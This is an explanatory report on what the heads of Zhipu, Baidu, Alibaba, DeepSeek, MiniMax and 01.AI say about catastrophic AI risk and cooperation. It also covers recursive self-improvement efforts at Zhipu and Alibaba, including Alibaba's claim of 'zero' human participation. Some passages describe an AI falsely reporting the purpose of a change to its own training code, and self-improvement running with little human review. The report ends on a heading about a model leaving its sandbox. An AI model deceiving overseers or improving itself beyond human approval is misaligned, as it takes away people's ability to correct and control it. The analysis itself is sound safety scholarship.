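# What the leaders of Chinese AI companies say about AI safety and international cooperation

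## Who runs China's leading AI companies, and how should their public words be read?

Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese companies that build or sell large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Their leaders decide how much to test a model before release, whether outsiders may download it, and how much the company deals with foreign laboratories. These decisions also matter outside China because developers in many countries run Chinese models on their own machines.

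Heads of American AI labs have written at length about the dangers of AI. In *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, an investor's newsletter post, Parekh (2026) compared their essays and remarks with four Chinese entries and concluded that China's AI leaders are not writing essays of this kind. The survey is weak because Parekh chose the entries himself. Still, the evidence of what China's AI leaders think comes mostly from speeches, earnings calls, interviews, letters to staff and signatures, many of them short and in Chinese.

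### The companies and their leaders

Baidu and Alibaba are the two older internet companies in the group. Robin Li co-founded Baidu in 2000 as a search engine and is its chairman and chief executive. Baidu trades on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, and its models are called Ernie. Alibaba began in 1999 as an online marketplace and trades in New York and Hong Kong. Two of its co-founders took over in September 2023, Joe Tsai as chairman and Eddie Wu as chief executive. Its models are called Qwen, and *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock*, in The Standard, reported that the company was preparing Qwen 3.5 in early 2026. AI is one of several businesses for both companies, and their leaders speak to shareholders who also care about advertising, shopping and cloud computing.

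Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in Beijing in 2019. Press reports differ on who its chief executive is. 财新's *智谱三杰* (2026), a profile from the business news outlet Caixin, lists Zhang Peng as chief executive, Tang Jie as chief scientist and Liu Debing as chairman. The company's stock exchange filing, 智谱's *於2026年6月22日舉行之年度股東會投票表決結果* (2026), is consistent with that. It lists Liu as chairman, Zhang as a director and Tang only as a shareholder, with about 6% of the shares in his own name. A report published on a Hunan news site on 9 November 2026, 王, 何 and colleagues' *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (2026), still named Zhang as chief executive. Zhang therefore holds the position with authority to make commitments for the company. Tang, whom the Chinese press calls the founder, sets out its research direction but has no seat on the board.

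Zhipu has traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026. It changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. that July and plans a second listing in Shanghai, according to IT之家's *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026). It builds the GLM models. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) named GLM-5.2 as the current one in July. Much of Zhipu's growth comes from selling access to these models over the internet. Its revenue rose nearly fivefold to 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*.

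In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending listed foreign organizations controlled American goods, software or technology without a license. The department said Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing does not forbid Zhipu from talking with American laboratories, but any exchange of chips or controlled technology would need legal review. Zhang now presents independence from foreign hardware as a selling point. In the November speech that 王 and colleagues covered, he described training and running Zhipu's models entirely on large clusters of Chinese-made chips.

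Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, came to AI from finance. He grew up in a village in Guangdong, earned engineering degrees from Zhejiang University, and made a fortune from the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to a Reuters story that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried on 27 February 2025. DeepSeek grew out of that fund in 2023 and has not listed its shares. In January 2025 it released R1, a cheap reasoning model that competed with far costlier American ones and set off a stock market sell-off of more than $1 trillion. Within weeks Liang was invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*).

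Yan Junjie, a former executive at the image-recognition company SenseTime, founded MiniMax around the end of 2021 and remains its chief executive. The company has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. It makes language models, video generators and a companion app. Its newest language model in mid-2026 was M3, which can be downloaded. MiniMax is still a small business, with 2025 revenue of $79 million according to 可 (2026), *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*, an article in China's National Business Daily.

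Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023 and is still its chief executive. The company no longer trains frontier models. In January 2025 it stopped developing very large models and moved most of its pretraining team (the people who build a model from raw data) and its infrastructure team to Alibaba's cloud division, according to 虎嗅's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练，全面转向政企AI定制化服务* (2026). In *对话李开复*, a June 2026 interview with 宋 (2026), Lee called foundation models a war of resources and said the company had asked itself how much money it would take to come first and how likely it was to succeed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, dates his concession to DeepSeek's rise and reports plans for a Hong Kong listing in 2027.

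01.AI now customizes DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models for businesses and governments, and it closed its own public model platform in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). Lee's statements from before 2025 should therefore be read as those of a competitor in the race to build the strongest models, and his later ones as those of a customer of three of the other five companies who has a strong interest in their continuing to give models away.

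### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and the word anquan

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A developer can keep the model closed, so that outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, or publish its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights. People often loosely call such models "open source", though the training data and code may stay private. The developer cannot take back a copy once someone has downloaded it, which is why people so often mention danger when they discuss open weights.

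Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. One path is misuse. Singer and colleagues give the examples of help with making dangerous pathogens and AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. The other is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Much of what company leaders say about "risk" is about other problems, which may include fraud, false information, leaked data, lost jobs or content that the authorities forbid. Those remarks are not evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

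The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes these leaders' statements harder to interpret because it covers both "safety" and "security". In English-language discussion of AI, "safety" usually means keeping a system from doing harm, while "security" means protecting a system, a company or a state from attackers, so a translator has to choose between them. In a July 2026 letter to staff, Tang Jie wrote that the stronger the capability, the firmer the *anquan* constraints must be ("能力越强大，安全约束机制也必须越稳固"). If *anquan* means "safety" here, Tang wants limits on what a powerful model can do to people, but if it means "security", the concern could be hackers and theft. The context favors "safety", since Tang goes on to promise research into how models reach their decisions, but short quotations in news stories often leave out such context.

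English headlines can hide the ambiguity between "safety" and "security". In *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, Popa (2026) reports Tang's view that "AI security comes from openness, not barriers". If this is about security, it is the old software argument that open code is more secure because many people inspect it and someone finds the flaws. But the original word was probably *anquan*, which covers both meanings, so Tang could equally have meant that publishing a powerful model makes it less likely to do harm, which is a much more disputed claim.

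Even an official name can change in translation. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched a body to serve as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues give its English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the Chinese name puts "development" before *anquan*.

### Where they speak, and to whom

| Setting | Main audience | What it costs to speak there |
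|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, each summer | Chinese officials, foreign delegations, customers, investors | Little for a speech on the official theme; a good deal for one that embarrasses the hosts |
| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen, each autumn | Officials, diplomats, state media | Much the same |
| Earnings calls | Shareholders and analysts | Legal liability for misleading statements, and a quick verdict from the share price |
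| Press interviews | Customers, recruits, the wider public | The risk of an unguarded answer in print |
| Letters to staff that reach the press | Employees, then investors and rivals | A promise that employees can hold the writer to |
| Signed statements | Foreign governments, researchers, other companies | A lasting public text to compare with later conduct |

The two conferences are partly state occasions. Government bodies organize the Shanghai meeting, and Singer and colleagues treated its July 2025 edition as a test of how seriously China's top leaders took frontier safety. 人民日报's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026), the People's Daily account of the Wuzhen summit of 2–5 November 2026, reports about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. The summit's official theme began with the words "open source and openness". Gao Xi, a research engineer who spoke for DeepSeek on the main stage, praised open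 source as a way to speed up technical breakthroughs. The remark may well have been sincere, but it repeated the summit's theme, so it reveals little about what DeepSeek would say to a less friendly audience. The People's Daily account quotes none of the nine leaders profiled above, though this does not show that they stayed away.

Internal letters are less candid than they look. Yan Junjie's letter is dated 10 July 2026 and Tang Jie's 11 July, and by 12 July the National Business Daily had published a comparison of the two. Both appeared within days of the date when early investors in the two companies could first sell large blocks of shares. A chief executive who writes to staff in such a week can expect shareholders to read the letter too.

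### Limits on what they can say

Chinese executives know that a badly received speech can have serious consequences. In October 2020, Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market debut up to that time, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Ma then disappeared from public view for months.

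Beijing instructed DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, according to the Reuters story in Dawn. The claim is plausible but not established, because it rests on one unnamed person "familiar with Chinese official thinking". The instruction, if it exists, would not fully explain Liang's silence, because he was already reserved. A former employer described him as "low-key and introverted", and according to the same Reuters story he gave no interviews after July 2024, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek a national asset. Gao's appearance at Wuzhen suggests that the company can speak in public when that suits the authorities.

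Chinese AI leaders also face limits on travel, so a company's absence from a meeting in the United States is poor evidence that it does not want to talk. In early March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States, though they had not banned such trips. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, officials feared leaks of sensitive information, American purchases of valuable technology, and the detention of executives as diplomatic leverage. High-Flyer went further and held the passports of key DeepSeek staff, according to a report by The Information that NDTV relayed.

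### Which evidence counts for more

The five kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest, are an act that involves a sacrifice, a signature, a prepared speech, an offhand remark and silence. They are ranked by how much each one commits the leader, not by how sincere it is. An offhand remark may be closer to what a leader believes than a speech a communications department drafted, but the company can disown the remark the next day.

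Acts that give up money, time or capability the company could have kept rank highest as evidence, because an insincere person has a reason not to do them. But they are evidence only of the beliefs that would motivate them. In his July letter, Yan Junjie gave up his pay until MiniMax reaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He also pledged personal shares equal to 4% of the company to long-serving staff over four years, and another 1% to open-source communities. The shares were worth about HK$4.2 billion at the company's market value that weekend. If he carries this out, it will be strong evidence that he is committed to the company's goal, but not evidence of how dangerous he thinks that goal is. Comparable evidence of concern about safety would be delaying a release, withholding a model or visibly spending a large amount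 on testing.

Signing a commitment is easier, but it leaves a fixed text with a date and a name that outsiders can check conduct against. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024. A prepared speech shows what a company is willing to say on record to a given audience. It counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interest or the host's theme, and repetition adds little. In November 2026, for instance, Zhang Peng listed the same four tasks for the industry that Tang Jie had listed in July. The two lists are evidence of one company position, not of two leaders reaching the same view independently.

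Silence comes last because it can have so many causes. A leader may have no opinion, dislike interviews, lack permission to speak, or see nothing to gain from discussing the subject. At least two of these probably apply to Liang, so his silence doesn't show that he thinks the danger is small.

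## What have Zhipu's leaders said about catastrophic risk?

Zhipu's leaders have gone further on catastrophic risk than the heads of the other five companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist, has promised a very large sum for research into how AI models work inside. But he has also told the company to build AI that trains itself, which he regards as a step toward superintelligence.

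### Zhang Peng and the call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In a single sentence, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supports it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). They did not specify who would enforce the ban or decide that the conditions had been met.

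A short preamble, reposted with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It mentions human extinction among the possible consequences, so Zhang signed a text about catastrophic risk.

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on safety, includes a table of who had signed at eight of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud. Zhang was the only corporate leader listed. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also signed. The table did not cover Baidu, MiniMax or 01.AI. At least one other AI executive signed: the institute's newsletter also named Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI.

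Three weeks before the statement came out, at the release of the GLM-4.6 model on 30 September 2025, Zhang told reporters that the concept of superintelligence was too vague to attach to a specific date, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). He said that something people call superintelligence might exist by 2030, but that it would probably surpass humans only in some respects. AI of that kind would not meet the definition in the statement's preamble. Zhang therefore seems to have supported a ban on something he did not expect within five years, so he had less to lose by signing than someone who thought superintelligence was close.

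### Two earlier signatures

Zhang had signed a warning of this kind before. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and agree on joint statements about severe AI risks. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs. IDAIS's published list of signatories includes Zhang for the Beijing statement of March 2024 and Tang for the Venice statement of September 2024. It includes no serving leader of Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax or 01.AI for the Oxford, Beijing or Venice meetings.

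IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, is more specific than the 2025 call for a ban. The signatories warned that misuse and loss of control could both pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One forbids a system to copy or improve itself, or to build new AI at least as capable as itself, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Others forbid seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of this. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers and asked them to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

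Tang did not sign the Beijing statement, but he did sign the one from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Under that statement, developers of frontier models must demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". Both men had therefore accepted limits on self-improving AI almost two years before Tang announced that Zhipu would build it.

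### Tang Jie's letter of July 2026

Tang announced this in an 11 July 2026 letter to staff titled "The great wave has come" (巨浪已来). The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr obtained and published the full letter, and Popa reports that Bloomberg also reviewed it.

Tang's letter defines AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, which is an unusually demanding standard. He sees superintelligence as the stage beyond AGI and called the movement toward it irreversible. He cited a Google DeepMind report which argues that many AGI copies could together amount to a superintelligence, even if no single model ever surpassed a person, because they would think far faster than people and freely share what they learn. In the report's scenario, the number of copies grows tenfold a year and reaches 100 million after five years.

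For the next two years Tang wants Zhipu to put research ahead of quick revenue, under a plan he named "Touch High". It has four goals:

- **Long tasks.** A model should carry a project through weeks, months or years and remember what it has learned. Tang's example is designing a new cancer drug molecule, which the model would split into thousands of steps by itself.
- **Autonomous agent systems.** Thousands of AI agents with different skills would debate, review one another's code and divide up resources, without a person directing each step.
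- **Full self-training.** AI would generate its own training data, partly by competing against other AI. Zhipu would also let the system restructure its own code inside a "safe sandbox" (安全沙盒), a closed-off computing environment meant to keep mistakes from reaching anything outside.
- **Extreme safety governance.** This is the translation in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Tang wrote that he most wanted to stress this goal.

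Tang wanted self-training so that models could improve faster than the physical limits of human engineers allow. But engineers also notice when something has gone wrong, and Tang did not explain who or what would do that in their place.

Tang rejected adding safety "patches" to a finished model. He wants Zhipu to write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms, so that training itself teaches the model what it may do. He described no method for this, and ethical norms are notoriously hard to state as axioms. Because the axioms include national law, part of this approach also has little to do with catastrophic risk. A model can refuse every topic that Chinese law forbids and still escape its operators' control.

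Other passages clearly concern extreme danger. Tang pointed out that a leading foreign company had held back the full release of its best model because of the risks, and he told staff that his urgency was not groundless worry. He wrote that work toward superintelligence must advance in step with research on "superalignment", which means keeping AI that is far smarter than people true to human intentions. He added that once a technology can change the course of civilization, safety becomes the condition for anyone being allowed to use it. But near the end he wrote that not reaching the summit is failure ("不登顶，就是失败"), and he set no condition under which Zhipu would slow down or stop.

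### Mechanistic interpretability and the ten-billion pledge

The letter's only measurable safety promise concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal calculations why it produced a particular output. A language model learns its rules during training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody can read what it has learned directly from those numbers.

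Researchers therefore give the model many different texts and record which of its internal units, called neurons, become active. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second, simpler network to split the activity into patterns that each ideally match one idea, such as a city, a programming error or flattery. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the model's answers change as predicted. If the answers do, the pattern helps cause the behavior rather than merely accompanying it. With enough of these patterns, researchers can trace part of the route from a question to an answer.

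The method matters for loss of control because a model's account of its reasons may be false. An AI system might propose a change to its training code and report that the change only saves memory. Engineers can test the new code, but only in situations they think of. If they also knew which internal patterns go with deception, they could check for those instead of relying on the system's report. But current methods explain only fragments of what a large model computes, so finding no such pattern would be weak evidence that the system is honest. Self-training makes the task harder because each new model may work differently inside from the one researchers have just studied.

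Tang wrote that Zhipu plans to commit "百亿级资源" (resources on the order of ten billion) to this research, a figure National Business Daily repeated the same day. He did not name a currency, and "resources" could include computing time and salaries as well as cash. The two-year period applies to the whole Touch High plan, and he gave no separate schedule for interpretability.

If Tang meant yuan, the pledge is worth about $1.5 billion, more than ten times Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026. Only investors could supply that much. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, reports that two days before the letter, Zhipu announced it would sell about HK$31.4 billion of new shares and spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. Ten billion yuan would be more than a third of those proceeds. The commentary lists their uses as research and computing infrastructure,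 commercial expansion and acquisitions, and working capital. Interpretability could come under research, but it is not listed separately.

### What has happened since the letter

Zhipu has been much more definite about funding self-improvement. In September 2026 it raised another 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% for recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. The 60% is about 20 billion yuan, twice the interpretability pledge if that was also in yuan. Zhipu also set out its self-improvement plans in a company announcement, and investors can hold it to that more easily than to a letter to staff.

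In the announcement, Zhipu described how each generation of GLM models would help train the next. Models would generate and grade training data, with humans checking samples. Agents would turn real-world tasks into exercises, attempt them and write the programs that verify the results. Models would also improve the software used to train and run their successors.

Tang reported a first result on 17 September in a post on X, which 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) covered. Zhipu had to run its GLM-5.3-Flash model on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, with immature software and incomplete documentation. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, an agent built on GLM-5.3 did most of the work. The amount of work the system could handle roughly tripled in about two weeks.

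The agent succeeded largely because Tang's team changed the feedback it received. A report that throughput had fallen by 20% showed that something was wrong but not where, and a full test took hours. The team therefore built quick, narrow checks on whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option was faster under which conditions. With these, the agent traced one fault across two programming languages and cut the share of running time spent moving certain data from over 30% to under 1%.

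"We are still far from recursive self-improvement," Tang wrote, "but the smallest loop already exists." This description is fair, because the agent made a model cheaper and faster to run but not more intelligent. According to Yicai, Tang also said that each task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successors, which is a less direct link to stronger models.

The September work also shows how human control works in practice at Zhipu. Tang wrote that people still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. That is consistent with the Beijing red line, which allows self-improvement that humans approve and assist. How much protection human control gives depends on who decides which changes are high-risk, and on whether reviewers can keep up as the agents get faster. A sandbox also gives limited protection, because the results are meant for use outside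 it. For example, the open-source library Flash Linear Attention has already adopted one of the fixes.

By November Tang was speaking about the danger more directly. He called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and argued that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. This is the closest he has come to warning about loss of control, and it concerns the technology on which his company is most visibly spending money.

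### Can the signatures and the plan fit together?

| Question | What Zhang or Tang signed | What Tang has set out since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May AI improve itself? | Only with explicit human approval and assistance | Yes, in a sandbox, with human review of high-risk changes |
| Must safety come first? | Yes, superintelligence must wait for scientific consensus and public support | No, the two should advance together |
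| Who has to be convinced? | Scientists, the public and national authorities | Nobody in particular; Tang relies on openness and broad oversight |
| How much should go to safety? | At least a third of AI research budgets | Resources on the order of ten billion, currency not given |

Zhang's and Tang's positions conflict most over whether safety must come first. Zhang signed a demand that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, whereas Tang wants to develop it while researchers are still working on how to keep it safe.

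Zhang and Tang probably don't disagree, although Zhang, who runs the company, signed the call for a ban and Tang, who directs the research, wrote the letter. Tang also signed the Venice statement, and in November 2026 Zhang presented Tang's four goals as the tasks for the whole industry. A chief executive who objected to self-training would be unlikely to do that.

Differences in definition explain more. Zhang found the concept of superintelligence vague and expected only a partial version by 2030, so he may see no conflict between banning the full version and building the strongest models he can. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) similarly suggests that Chinese AI companies in general take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. This fits Zhang's September 2025 remarks much better than Tang's letter, in which Tang discussed superintelligence by name. What Tang calls AGI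 would have the combined intelligence of all humanity, so it would outperform every individual at nearly everything. It would therefore be superintelligence as the October 2025 statement defines it, and the ban that Zhang signed would cover it.

Reputation may have played a part. Zhipu had been on the US Entity List since January 2025, was less than three months from its stock market debut and wanted customers abroad. Signing alongside famous scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, could make the company look responsible without requiring it to give anything up immediately. 字母榜 likewise interprets the July letter as an attempt to steady confidence after the share sale. But DeepSeek and Alibaba could have gained similar credit, and their leaders did not sign. It is also odd to endorse a ban on the most powerful AI just before selling shares in a company whose stated goal is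 AGI.

The simplest explanation for this pattern is that Zhang and Tang are really worried. Both have endorsed warnings about extreme risk since March 2024, in texts that name specific dangers, and Tang raised the problem of oversight again when Zhipu was already spending heavily on self-improvement. Supporting a ban while continuing to build until there is one is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that stops alone loses staff and customers to its rivals, whereas a ban on everyone would leave its position much the same. But someone who reasons this way can be expected to say that he would stop if the others did, and neither Zhang's remarks of September 2025 nor Tang's letter includes such an offer.

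## What do the heads of Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI say about the dangers?

The heads of these five companies say much less about catastrophic risk than Zhang Peng and Tang Jie do at Zhipu. None of them is known to have signed a call to ban superintelligence, as Zhang did. When they name a danger, it is usually job loss. Kai-Fu Lee has also warned about autonomous weapons, but that was before he founded 01.AI. The most direct recent remarks about AI that might outgrow human control come from two employees, Chen Deli at DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu at Alibaba.

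### Baidu: Robin Li

Robin Li made his best-known remark on danger at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 18 May 2023. He said the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. He added that large models would create jobs rather than reduce employment. Ma (2023) recorded both remarks for China Daily in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*.

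In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot the same month, so Li was defending a product he had just brought to market. His argument also weighs the danger of slowing down, which a country can later reverse, against a catastrophe that causes mass deaths, which nobody can undo. The comparison works only if such a catastrophe is very unlikely, and Li's reported remarks don't address whether it is.

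At a big-data fair in Guiyang in May 2018, Li proposed four ethical principles for AI, the highest of which was that AI must be *anquan* and controllable (安全可控). His example was a self-driving car that hackers could turn into a weapon. The owner would lose control of the car because someone attacked it, but the loss of control that worries safety researchers can happen without an attacker.

Li again talked about Baidu's robotaxis when the conversation turned to worries about AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February 2025. People tolerate few accidents from self-driving cars, he said, so the company has to put passengers' safety first or lose their trust. He also described AI as a market led by regulators, in which the technology is ready but companies must wait for approval, according to 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news agency. His main message that day was about investment.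 Lim (2025), in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*, quoted him as saying that a company "cannot stop investing" while the technology moves so fast.

Li gave a fuller answer in a November 2025 interview with Time magazine, published two months later as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). Asked whether the United States was reckless to race ahead without safeguards, he said there should be guardrails but that they must not slow innovation. He argued that regulators can hardly expect to understand foundation models better than the people who build them, so they should stay half a step behind the technology, watch how it develops and then put in the right rules.

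This is sensible advice for dangers that first appear on a small scale. A city can learn from the first robotaxi collision and change its rules before many more happen. But Li did not distinguish these dangers from ones that might cause the most harm the first time they occur, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and for those the advice is poor.

He also told Campbell that he was not convinced AGI would ever exist, at least as one model that is better than everyone at everything, and that he didn't think about it much. This doubt probably explains part of Li's silence about loss of control, since it gives him little reason to fear superintelligence. The view also suits Baidu, because Li admitted that the company probably could not match what Google and OpenAI spend on training, and he wants customers and investors to judge it by its applications.

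Li has changed his mind about jobs, or at least his emphasis. In 2023 he said that large models would not reduce employment. By November 2025 he expected "downward pressure for employment" in the near term, though he still thought technology would create more jobs in the long run. He suggested data labeling as a remedy, in which workers mark up text and images so that models can learn from them. Baidu had helped many Chinese cities set up labeling centers that employ thousands of people. But AI companies, including Zhipu, are trying to automate labeling.

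Li's most recent major speech, at Baidu's developer conference in Beijing on 13 May 2026, came closer to the subject of control than anything he told Time. Its theme was "self-evolution". According to TechNode (2026), he predicted that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, would learn from their surroundings, check and correct their own results, and improve the way they work. Once they could do this, they would need far less human intervention. Li also expected more than 10 billion agents to be active every day worldwide, and he wanted managers to move from supervision and control toward setting goals and delegating authority.

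Li presented all of this as progress, and TechNode's account mentions no danger. But an agent that judges its own work can repeat an error without anyone noticing, and people could inspect only a tiny share of what 10 billion agents do. Li said that companies must let AI operate within a "verifiable" framework. He seems to have meant that a business should be able to tell whether a task is finished, which is easier than telling whether an agent did something it shouldn't have along the way. These problems can arise without AGI, so they matter even if Li's doubts about AGI are right.

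### Alibaba: Eddie Wu and Joe Tsai

Alibaba's Eddie Wu, by contrast, expects superintelligence and talks about it openly. At the company's annual Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, he said that AGI now appeared inevitable and that AI would then surpass people and improve itself. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, an essay that includes an English transcript of the speech, afraw (2025) called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

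Wu described three stages. AI first learns from people by training on the text they have put online. It then assists them by using tools, writing code and breaking large goals into steps. In the third stage it surpasses them, which Wu thought would require two breakthroughs. AI must take in data directly from the physical world, because at present it often gets only people's summaries. It must also learn to retrain itself, which includes building its own training infrastructure and upgrading its architecture. Wu said millions of small adjustments would add up to a self-evolving system, from which early forms of superintelligence would emerge.

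The third stage is recursive self-improvement, which the Beijing red lines of 2024 permit only with explicit human approval and assistance. In the transcript, Wu names no danger in this stage and gives people no particular role in supervising it. He talks instead about cured diseases, new materials, clean energy and travel to the stars. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), a separate summary of the speech, likewise lists "super scientists" and freedom from 80% of routine work among its key points. Wu presents this as liberation, unlike Li, who sees pressure on jobs. At Wuzhen that November, Wu again said that AI's potential to liberate productivity and humanity itself would surpass all expectations, according to *Chinese tech leaders spotlight AI future at World Internet Conference* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

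A year later, on 22 September 2026, Wu told the next Apsara conference that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as humans today and will one day do more than 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported that he expected machines to eventually handle 99.9% of cognitive work, which is the same forecast expressed as a share of the total. Wu treats the implied increase of more than 30,000 times as the size of the market still to be won.

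The same ratio would make AI hard to oversee. If humans do only a thousandth of all thinking, they could check only a small fraction of what machines do, even if they did nothing else. They would have to rely on other machines to check the rest, and would need some reason to trust those machines. Wu ended his speech by claiming that people become more powerful as AI does, which is true only as long as AI does what people want.

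Wu also named recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence, according to 李 (2026) in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026) also reports that he told the audience Alibaba is exploring it. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the Qwen language-model project, gave the technical details. In his account, as relayed by the technology blog 锌产业, Qwen3.8-Max read test logs and user feedback to find its weaknesses, then built training data to correct them, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. Data that worked on a small model was used to train the large one. The process ran for more than a month and produced 33 useful rounds of improvement. Together with other training techniques, it raised the model's score on an independent intelligence index from 40 to 45.

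Li wrote that people took "zero part" (零参与) in this. The phrase is probably too strong, because somebody must have started the run and decided to release the result. Alibaba presented the absence of people as part of the achievement, but when Tang Jie reported similar work that same month, Zhipu's first loop of self-improvement, he stressed the work that people still did. Neither account proves how much supervision took place.

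Wu came closest to discussing safety when he mentioned alignment, which usually means making AI pursue what people intend. While introducing models that speak, draw and make videos, he said that a clever brain is not enough, and that AI must also understand sounds, images, facial expressions and movement, and align with human culture, taste and values. Good taste makes a video generator a better product, but it doesn't protect against a system that resists correction.

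Associated Press' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) noted that Wu was speaking while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. On an earnings call two months later, on 19 November, Wu said that the long-term pace at which Alibaba improves its models would become "more controllable", by which he meant that the company would have enough chips. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reported the remark as part of his plans for new processors and computing capacity.

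Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, speaks abroad more often than Wu, usually about investment. His best-known warning about AI came at a bank's conference in Hong Kong in March 2025, when he said that companies were starting to build data centers without knowing who would use them, and that this could become a bubble. *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) reports that in Paris in June 2026 he described Alibaba's strategy of investing in every layer of AI and finding out later which ones make money. His warning about a bubble concerns losses to shareholders and doesn't show what he thinks about catastrophic risk.

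### An Alibaba researcher on a model that left its sandbox

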